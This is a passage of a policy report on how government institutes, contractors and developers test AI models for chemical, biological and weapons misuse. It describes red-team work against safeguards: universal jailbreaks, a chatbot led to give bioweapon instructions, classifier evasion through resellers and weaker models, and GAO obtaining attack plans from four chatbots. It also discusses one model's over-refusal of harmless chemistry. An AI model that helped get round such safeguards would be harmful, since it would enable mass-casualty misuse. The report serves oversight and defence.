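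Recent tests suggest that language models are also better at knowledge than at laboratory decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best models beat the average human expert on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but struggle with some basic tasks. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) compared models using private experimental data and found that they did reasonably well on simple questions about small molecules, but were much weaker at predicting reaction outcomes and choosing a catalyst.

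This is somewhat reassuring about what novices could do with a chatbot in 2026, but less so about trained chemists, who can spot a bad prediction and try again. The reassurance may also be temporary, since *onepot-Bench 0* identifies what would help the models improve, including private data and feedback from real experiments.

Developers cannot rely on their biology tests to cover any of this. A good government chemical test would benefit developers that run none of their own. Anthropic, for example, ran no chemical tests of its own for Claude Opus 4.

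### DualChem: 600 questions with two possible purposes

Scale and the institute announced their partnership, a joint research and development agreement, in February 2025. Experts chose DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions cover subjects such as designing molecules and the procedures for making them.

Scale says that earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions that someone could ask for a good or a bad purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said that the same process might produce a useful material or a harmful one, so the wording of a question does not show what the person wants.

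Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally got about 50% of the 600 questions right, and the best got about 67%. With that many questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the best models are clearly better than the typical one, but two models only three points apart could be equally good.

It is harder to say how dangerous a score of 67% is, because FedScoop's article gives no score for human chemists, who might get 40% or 90%. The article also reports only the company's own figures.

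The results on refusals are more useful. Even when the models recognised a question as possibly dual use, they answered it in most cases.

This is not necessarily a failure. Most people who ask about an industrial process probably work with one or are studying it, and a model that refused every question whose answer could conceivably be misused would be useless to them. *onepot-Bench 0* found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came close to this, refusing almost everything, including harmless chemistry, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

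More seriously, the models did not seem to weigh risk against benefit. Sehwag expected them to refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but did not find this pattern.

A model's overall refusal rate may not show whether it refuses the right questions. Suppose a test has 100 useful, low-risk questions and 100 high-risk questions with little benefit. One model answers 70 of each, while another answers all of the useful ones and 40 of the risky ones. Both refuse 60 of the 200 questions, but the second model is safer and more helpful.

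The models' judgements of how serious the questions were also varied a great deal compared with the experts'. Instructing a model to refuse the most dangerous requests will not work well if it cannot identify them. Specialists could help by rating examples for the developer to train on, much as NNSA checked the labels for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

### Why the questions stay secret

The questions are held back mainly because models learn widely distributed tests, as Fenkell explained. Once a question is on the internet, it can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember the answer without being able to work it out.

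Suppose a model could answer half of a test's questions without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It gets that fifth right, plus half of the rest, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. The testers would think the model had become better at dual-use chemistry when it had only memorised some of the answers. They could also underestimate a model's ability if its developer had trained it to refuse the published questions but not similar ones.

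The other reason for secrecy is that good questions about weapons can themselves be sensitive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model's results on the public WMDP-Chem test, which has 408 multiple-choice questions. According to the report, the questions cover related or preparatory knowledge and leave out information too sensitive to publish. Anyone can repeat the test, but it cannot directly cover the most worrying subjects, as a secret test could.

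NIST has made a similar choice in its wider AI testing programme. According to Defense One (2026), the programme planned its first evaluations for August 2026 and asks data suppliers for datasets that the public cannot access. CAISI has also treated the matter as unsettled. In a list of research questions, NIST asks how releasing a benchmark helps or limits later testing.

Secrecy also prevents outside chemists from checking whether DualChem's questions are fair and its answers correct. They have to trust Scale, in which Meta, one of the big developers, bought a 49% stake in 2025. CAISI could reduce this problem by letting a few independent chemists inspect a random sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement.

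Test questions may not stay secret for long, even if testers keep them off the internet. Anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer the questions, though not the answers. The questions then stay secret only if the developer doesn't store them or use them for training.

Even a perfectly secret test becomes less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, 2026) analysed biology tests with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker models. It found that many of the tasks were no longer informative. A question that every model gets right cannot show which is best. DualChem can still measure improvement, because the best models get about 200 questions wrong, but it will need harder questions as they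 improve.

### What a contractor's test can replace

DualChem can replace some repetitive work. Without it, a government chemist might have to question each new model from scratch, and two chemists could easily ask different questions. With a fixed test, the centre can compare 30 models on the same questions, repeat the comparison whenever a developer updates one, and avoid relying on the developer's own test.

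The test cannot measure uplift, however, because it has no human participants. Scale has studied uplift separately, in a trial of biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. Hong and colleagues found no such clear benefit in their laboratory trial, so even a trial with human participants may provide little evidence about practical work if it takes place entirely on a computer.

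DualChem also cannot replace red-teaming by specialists, who can notice a danger that nobody thought to include in the test. *SciHazard* (2026) argues that existing tests of dangerous scientific knowledge mostly check whether a model remembers facts, and that automated grading lacks the expertise to judge the real risk of an answer. DualChem's realistic questions may partly avoid the first problem, but a fixed set of questions doesn't allow follow-up on a suspicious answer.

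Contractors can also do some of this work. In October 2025, CAISI selected Signature Science, the firm that had tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, to develop chemical and biological benchmarks. CAISI could place orders worth up to $3 million, according to Signature Science (2025). The firm's services include laboratory studies of uplift and red-teaming by chemical and biological threat experts. The same firm may work for both a developer and the government that checks that developer, so CAISI would need to know about any contracts the firm has with developers.

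Fenkell accepts that the government has to interpret the results and make the policy decisions. He also says Scale could build similar tests for any domain the government cares about. Chemistry was one of the easier places to start, because so much of the knowledge is public. For nuclear weapons design, a contractor would need cleared staff and a secure facility just to write the questions.

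## The British approach: specialists inside a government institute

UK AISI employs its own specialists, while the US centre depends on other agencies for much of its weapons expertise. The two have often tested the same companies' models. Britain founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it tested more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years.

### Staff, budget and links to defence

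UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, they came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and included weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The government had backed the institute with £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

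Having specialists on staff makes repeated testing easier. A biologist and a machine-learning researcher can attack a safeguard one week and the repaired version the next, without waiting for another agency to lend someone. But the 100 employees also cover hacking, AI systems that might escape human control, and the effects of chatbots on society, so only some of them work on weapons. Staff who have left an intelligence agency may also lose access to new intelligence.

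UK AISI therefore still needs partners. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* reported that in November 2024 it joined the new laboratory alongside other members including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Another member was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus* (2025) described a direct partnership between UK AISI and Dstl to assess AI risks. It is unclear how often Dstl scientists take part in tests, or how much access they have to the models.

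UK AISI's Chem-Bio team studies how far advanced models could enable chemical and biological harm. It passes its findings to leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Not everyone on the team needs a background in weapons. A 2025 job advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, sought a specialist in applying machine learning to biology or chemistry.

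### From safety to security

The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a government statement quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

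Peter Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. This seems to have been largely true. The institute was already testing models for chemical and biological risks, and ten months later it was still publishing research on political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

Some critics worried more about the new defence partnership than about the name. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the work with Dstl as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security, where it thinks the systems carry significant risks of their own. If UK AISI both tested models and helped the armed forces to use them, it could face a conflict of interest like the US government's, which both tested Anthropic's models and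 was a customer of the company.

The examples in Kyle's letter did not include nuclear or radiological weapons, and UK AISI's main public report does not cover them either. The institute may work on them in secret, but its published research offers little help to a developer with questions about nuclear risks.

### What UK AISI found in chemistry and biology

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first overall account of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. For the report, staff wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. They compared the models' answers with those of people who had a PhD or equivalent experience.

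| Test | Experts' score | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher, or about 61% |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | 44% | Almost 90% higher, or about 83% |
| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts for the first time |

The experts' scores look low because UK AISI made the questions difficult and spread them over a wide range of subjects. A specialist in one area of biology may know little about another, while a language model is trained on text about all of them. The scores are therefore better evidence that a model could replace a group of advisers than that it outperforms any one of them as a scientist.

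UK AISI also asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Other AI models graded each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant it lacked something essential. An automated grader can pass a protocol that looks plausible but doesn't work, so the institute tested some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. A year later, they still struggled with the start-to-finish design of plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering.

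In a study of non-experts, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The published range, presumably the 95% interval, was 2.8 to 7.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. How many more people succeed with AI depends on how many would have succeeded without it. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure with AI would be about 20%, and if half had succeeded, it would be about 82%.

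Writing a protocol is also much easier than carrying it out. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks using a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The most diligent novices may also have asked the most questions, so this does not prove that the model caused their success. The institute gives no success rate for a comparison group in these laboratory studies, but it hopes to publish more of this work.

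The trial by Hong and colleagues, which did have a comparison group, found no significant benefit. Active Site wrote in its own account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that many experts had predicted a larger effect.

Both sets of findings may be right, because a person can fail to get an answer that the model is able to give. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI help scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of those models may have been newer than the ones the novices used, so the comparison is rough.

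In October 2026, UK AISI published two studies of specialised biological AI tools, which do jobs such as predicting protein structures. Some developers keep parts of these tools private to limit misuse. With SecureBio, UK AISI built a test of whether coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) can recreate a private tool from what its developer has published. If they can, keeping the tool private offers less protection than its developer may think.

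The other study examined removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models whose weights are public. Some developers have used this safeguard to justify publishing a model. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), UK AISI found that filtering protein models' data weakened the targeted abilities without much damage to others. However, the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the weights can attempt.

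### Attacking the developers' safeguards

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. In a 2026 demonstration for a New York Times reporter, its staff got an unnamed chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon after it had at first refused. UK AISI acknowledges that a successful attack does not show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it.

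Some safeguards have nevertheless become much harder to defeat. UK AISI compared attacks on the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. This is only one pair of systems, and UK AISI found far less progress at some companies and for harmful requests outside biology. More capable models also did not always have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

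The most detailed account of how UK AISI works with a developer is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May 2025, the British team tested the biological safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI provided:

- versions of the models that had fewer restrictions
- unfinished versions of the safeguards
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations

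OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the team could test the others separately, and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. A real attacker would have had none of this help. It was meant to let UK AISI find weaknesses faster than an attacker could, so an outsider could not necessarily have found the same ones.

The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers. UK AISI then attacked the new version.

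OpenAI does not state how long these repairs took. It fixed two other vulnerabilities, reported by CAISI, within one business day, but those concerned the security of users' accounts and computer sessions in ChatGPT agent, not biological weapons.

By the end, universal attacks on the full set of safeguards required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably notice and ban an ordinary user who set off that many, but this defence works only if somebody acts on the warnings. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

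The British and American institutes tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving them versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could begin with an attack that worked on the unprotected model and adapt it as Anthropic added defences. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to success.

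Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses individually. One discovery led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. The teams were in contact every day at critical times. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took or distinguish the British findings from the American ones.

Testers found weaknesses before and after Anthropic released the models. OpenAI also did not tie the British work to any single launch. This gave the specialists time to learn how the safeguards worked, which a short test before release would not have allowed. Neither company delayed release until its testers could find no more weaknesses.

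### What UK AISI publishes and what it withholds

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It decided to publish more because the technology was advancing quickly. The government's factsheet on the December report, *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes the aim as cutting through "hype and misinformation".

Publication lets people without security clearances challenge the work. A biologist can argue that the expert scores come from the wrong experts, and a statistician can ask for the success rates behind the 4.7. Anyone can compare the institute's claims about novices with the trial by Hong and colleagues. Nobody outside government can challenge NNSA's tests of Claude in this way, because NNSA has not published them.

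UK AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tests, and it says in its research agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. These omissions are reasonable for questions about weapons.

Leaving out the names of the models is harder to justify. The December report combines results without naming models or companies, so a hospital choosing a chatbot cannot find out whether its supplier made the system whose safeguards took ten minutes to break or the one whose safeguards took seven hours. This also spares companies with weak safeguards embarrassment and denies public credit to those that spent heavily on them.

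UK AISI has published results for named models before. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which UK AISI tested jointly with the US institute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed the other models in biological research, while o1 did about as well as the older GPT-4o. In April 2026, UK AISI published findings on Claude Mythos Preview within six days of the model's announcement. Anthropic had held the model back because of its hacking abilities. UK AISI can therefore publish findings on a named model quickly when it and the developer are willing, and it could publish the approximate strength of each company's biological safeguards without describing how to defeat them.

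### Is a public institute more independent?

Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". UK AISI has some independence from them. Taxpayers fund it, and it writes its own test questions. It has also publicly reported that it got past the safeguards of every system it tested, which a contractor hoping for more work from those companies might have said less bluntly.

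However, UK AISI depends on the companies for access. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists it among the outside organisations that have tested the company's models. Raconteur describes the institute's findings as nonbinding, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions any British power to delay a release. UK AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, and cites this as one reason it may underestimate them.

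Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Mythos when no other government organisation outside the United States had it. This suggests that the company valued the institute's work, but it could have refused access. UK AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since a badly timed criticism could lead one to withhold its next model.

The institute can test models whose weights are public without the developer's agreement, because it can download them. Kyle promised Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but it needs the developer's agreement to test the closed ones.

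The British government also wants support from the companies whose models it tests. The technology department's announcement of the institute's new name included a supportive statement from Anthropic (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine development. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be a separate non-profit, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as credit for using their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quoted praise for the plan from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to advise the Prime Minister on AI.

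None of that money goes to UK AISI, and there is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding because of it. But the ministers who fund the institute would now have more to lose from a public quarrel with either company. The Commons science committee could ask whether this affects the institute's work, but it would need unpublished results to answer properly.

UK AISI could make its independence easier to judge by stating, for each major model, whether it had access before release and whether the developer fixed the serious problems UK AISI found. Neither statement would help an attacker. But a developer that disliked the publicity could refuse access to its next model, and UK AISI would have no power to demand access.

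## After release: suspected weapons work and covert government tests

Once a model is public, its developer can see what people ask it for, and outsiders can test it without telling the company. In September 2026, Anthropic described scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, published the results of a covert test of four chatbots. GAO's test concerned explosives and the electrical grid, not CBRN weapons, but it is a rare public example of specialists checking whether a chatbot's advice would work.

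### Five research projects that worried Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to fraud. The part on biology has five cases:

| Research | Claude's help | Effect of the biological classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, including how it spreads and evades immunity | Editing of research documents, after the first requests failed | Blocked the first requests |
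| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Blocked nothing |
| Venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones | Let most of the work through |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Design work and quarterly progress reports | Let most of the work through |

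Anthropic says it noticed the chikungunya project in May 2026, when its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application.

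The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them. The operator returned within days, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents.

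The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the two models provided mainly clerical help, and counts the case as evidence that its safeguards work. This is partly right, since a stronger model would have helped more. But the researcher was planning experiments on a potential pandemic virus and still got weeks of help from the weaker models.

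In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic designed it to. It is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier could allow the beneficial uses of such work while preventing the harmful ones.

### Legitimate research or weapons work?

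Anthropic never established which it was. It wrote that the people involved were working scientists and that it did not claim they intended harm. It relied on three kinds of evidence, all of which can have innocent explanations: the science itself, the institution behind it, and the user's efforts to hide something.

Military institutes study tropical diseases partly because soldiers catch them. The poxvirus application proposed to delete a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus. That could be a first step towards a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The researcher might have been hiding a secret programme, or might not have wanted rivals to know what the laboratory was working on.

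The evidence of concealment is weaker than it first appears, because these users had to disguise their location to reach Claude at all. A scientist in the same country who wanted help with a malaria vaccine would have left many of the same traces. Anthropic's own figures support this caution. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

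Even an honest conversation with the scientists might not have settled the matter. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a good reason not to rely on a user's account of a project's purpose. But the argument is uncomfortable to use against an individual, because no scientist at a suspect institute could ever disprove it.

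Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide what the research was for. If a scientist had done the same work in a supported country, Anthropic would have had to judge the science.

### What went to government

Anthropic does not name any outside biologist, weapons specialist or agency that helped it assess the five cases. It may have consulted some privately, and its own investigators may have relevant experience. The closest its account comes to government expertise is citing international compliance assessments, which had raised concerns about the class of toxins in the venom case and about the use of AI for biological weapons in that location. These concerns change how suspicious the project looks, and Anthropic could hardly have learned of them from the user's conversations.

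In the chikungunya case, Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with "government authorities". It does not identify the authorities or say what they did with the information. For the other four cases, it mentions no specific referral, only a general practice of sharing intelligence with authorities and industry "where appropriate".

Anthropic therefore decided what to investigate, whom to ban and what to pass on, and then chose which cases to publish. The cases also support policies the company favours, such as keeping records of conversations and offering advanced biology only to vetted users. WDBO noted that the disclosure came two days after an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation over safety concerns, and while the company was planning to sell shares to the public. These circumstances don't make the cases untrue, but they do make an outside opinion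 more valuable. A biologist with a security clearance could have read the full exchanges and published a short verdict on each.

### GAO's covert test

The GAO investigators posed as ordinary users, so they didn't need any company's permission. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO dated its report (GAO-27-108814) 16 October and published it on 18 November.

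According to MeriTalk, the investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, they tested two, chosen at random, on a scenario in which an explosive device would cause mass casualties, and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. All four platforms resisted at some point, for example by refusing a request, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

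GAO then checked whether the plans would work. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits, described showing the explosives instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. Other experts confirmed that the attack on the grid would have an effect. The investigators also did their own research and visited sites.

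GAO judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that they contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that matched no scheduled event. The investigators changed some of their checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction. GAO said that the success of an actual attack would also depend on factors other than the information the platforms supplied.

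GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan. Walsh said the agency had argued internally about whether to publish at all.

### The companies' replies

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google wrote that it took the work very seriously and pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which owns Grok, listed improvements to its training and moderation.

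Anthropic objected to GAO's method. GAO had not measured what its investigators could have achieved without AI, so it could not calculate uplift. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation.

OpenAI raised the related problem that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators or other sources. The investigators assembled the plans themselves, drawing partly on outside material and their own experience, so someone with less experience might have got less out of the same answers.

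Anthropic also argued that the tests covered a single point in time and involved too few trials to compare the platforms, and GAO agreed. Each platform had one trial, and the scenarios differed, so one platform might have resisted longer only because its scenario involved a harder subject. Four successes out of four are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. If the investigators had an 80% chance of success each time, they would still succeed in all four tests about 41% of the time. One trial per platform was enough, however, for GAO to show that all four sets of safeguards could fail.

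A low rate of bad answers isn't very reassuring when a user needs only a few of them, or can combine answers that each look acceptable. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Walsh recalled one company's analysis of more than 300 prompts from GAO. About a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful, yet the investigators still got what they wanted. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and identified three, under 1%, that fell short of its policies, but GAO maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack.

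OpenAI also reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has verified this. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. The request is reasonable, and a private briefing would meet it without revealing details of the weaknesses to the public.

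### What the test implies for CBRN weapons

GAO's results provide little evidence of how well the same chatbots protect against CBRN misuse. Developers have built special classifiers for biological and nuclear subjects but have given explosives less of this attention. Anthropic wrote in September that it had "recently" launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, so these may not have existed when GAO tested Claude in the spring.

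The test is more informative about monitoring, which has to work for every kind of weapon. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A late suspension cannot take back information the user has already received. It could still prevent an attack if the company also alerted someone who could find the user, but it is unclear whether any of the four companies considered doing so.

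SpaceXAI told GAO that the investigators' paid American accounts were lower risk than free or foreign accounts, which is presumably true on average. Anthropic also considers who is using an account and from where, and all five of its biological cases involved users who had bypassed its regional restrictions. But an American planning an attack at home would probably have an ordinary American account, so companies that rely heavily on location could examine foreign virologists closely and miss that person.

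### What specialists can add after release

Walsh said that current AI could not work out the motive behind a question. Human reviewers can do better, mainly by using information from outside the conversation. A specialist in state weapons programmes might know an institute's history, or recognise that a project's stated purpose does not explain its experiments. When the chikungunya researchers later wrote about their virus, they emphasised functions it had lost rather than gained. Anthropic noted this, but a virologist with experience of military research would be better placed to judge whether the description was honest.

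Recognizing intent does not always require such expertise. In one of Anthropic's cases of conventional weapons development, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

Specialists can also judge whether an answer would work, which affects how urgently a company needs to act. GAO could get that judgment by showing the instructions to a bomb squad commander. Biology is harder because the relevant expert may never have seen anyone attempt the experiment. But someone who has run a high-containment laboratory could say whether Claude's help with bird flu had saved the researcher an afternoon or six months. Anthropic's description of that help as mainly clerical is its own estimate.

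The decision to refer a case depends on who could act on it. Police can visit a man who is planning to bomb a building in their city, but they can do little about a state laboratory abroad. An intelligence agency might want to know about the laboratory, and diplomats might raise it with the government concerned. Anthropic mentions advocacy, policy action and, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement as possible responses. A specialist from government would be more likely to know which office to contact.

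That specialist might also ask the company to wait before banning a user. A ban alerts the user and can leave the company unable to observe the project. After Anthropic's first bans in the chikungunya case, the operator returned, which allowed the company to learn more about the platform and see that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. There is no sign that Anthropic deliberately let this happen. An investigator might sometimes want to allow it, but the user could keep getting help with a weapons programme while the company watches.

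### Privacy

All of this requires someone to be able to look at users' conversations. When GAO examined the subject in October 2024, developers said they already monitored use of their models after release, and one said it collected information on users who broke its policies. Anthropic now lists offline monitoring and threat intelligence among its measures against chemical and biological weapons.

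The reseller in the poxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer's grant application caused the concern. Investigators may well have had to look at the work of people who had nothing to do with poxviruses to find the application and understand the account.

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their conversations. These agreements suit hospitals with patient records and drug companies with unpublished results. The platform in the chikungunya case used one to hide its customers' requests. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining at least some data. This is hard to dispute if the aim is to detect misuse, since investigators cannot examine conversations that were not kept. But many companies that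 have never abused this protection would have to give it up.

Anthropic also sees a benefit when researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" containing valuable defensive information, and gave the toxin case as an example. A government trying to anticipate a biological attack would want such information, but users may not like this. A scientist who pastes an unpublished progress report into a chatbot may not expect it to become intelligence, and one who learns of this may switch to a model that runs on a private computer, where no one can monitor its use.

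### The wrongly suspected researcher

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm. This was a sensible precaution, but Anthropic did name several of the viruses, and in a small field colleagues might guess who the scientists were.

As the story spread, reports also conveyed less of Anthropic's caution about the scientists' intentions. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz described "several potential plots" but also wrote that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. If the scientists' names had been public, many readers would have remembered the plots and forgotten that uncertainty.

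A false suspicion can do harm even if it never becomes public. A company that wrongly bans a virologist may delay a vaccine project. A mistaken referral to an intelligence agency could be worse, because the scientist may never learn of it or get a chance to explain, and could later have trouble getting a visa or a job. A second reviewer can correct a classifier's false alarm within minutes, but an error in a government file may last for years. A specialist who knows what normal research looks like could prevent some of these mistakes before the company refers anyone.

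Anthropic prefers to vet users before giving them its most capable help with biology, as it already does with Claude Mythos 5.1. A known scientist at a known institution would then attract less suspicion for asking an alarming question. This approach disadvantages people who are harder to vet, such as independent researchers and staff at new laboratories, and scientists in countries that the programme excludes.

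### When should a company report?

The decision to report a user is easy when the user clearly threatens to kill people. Anthropic wrote that if malicious users always stated their intentions, it would report them to the relevant authorities. Its five biological cases contain no such statement, and users and officials can't tell from the phrase "where appropriate" what would be enough for a referral.

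Companies that fear prosecution may report too much, passing on anything doubtful. In April, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal case against OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. He alleges that the chatbot gave advice on preparing the attack, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI и Google выдали аудиторам Конгресса США сведения*. If Anthropic had reported all 35 research efforts from its 30-day review, and found as many new ones every month, it would have sent the government about 420 reports a year, most of them about ordinary science, and someone with the right expertise would have had to read them.

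Companies also have reasons to report too little. A referral can anger customers who expected privacy, and it creates a record that the company's product may have helped with weapons work.

Senator Hassan wants AI companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. That rule would cover someone planning to bomb a building, but it might not cover the virus and toxin research, which may have been legal where it took place. To cover such cases, a rule would have to describe the kinds of research, institutions and concealment that together justify a referral, and a company would need help from weapons specialists to apply it.

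## Secrecy and political control of US testing in 2026

The US government specialists who test AI models work in the executive branch, so the president can change what they test for, whom they report to and what they publish. President Biden divided the work between NNSA, Commerce and other agencies in a memorandum. President Trump rescinded and replaced it about 19 months later, in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

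The new memorandum, NSPM-11, is mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. The Congressional Research Service's summary, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions joint testing with industry but not who now tests models for CBRN risks. NNSA and the other agencies may have kept testing models, but Biden's instructions to do so no longer applied.

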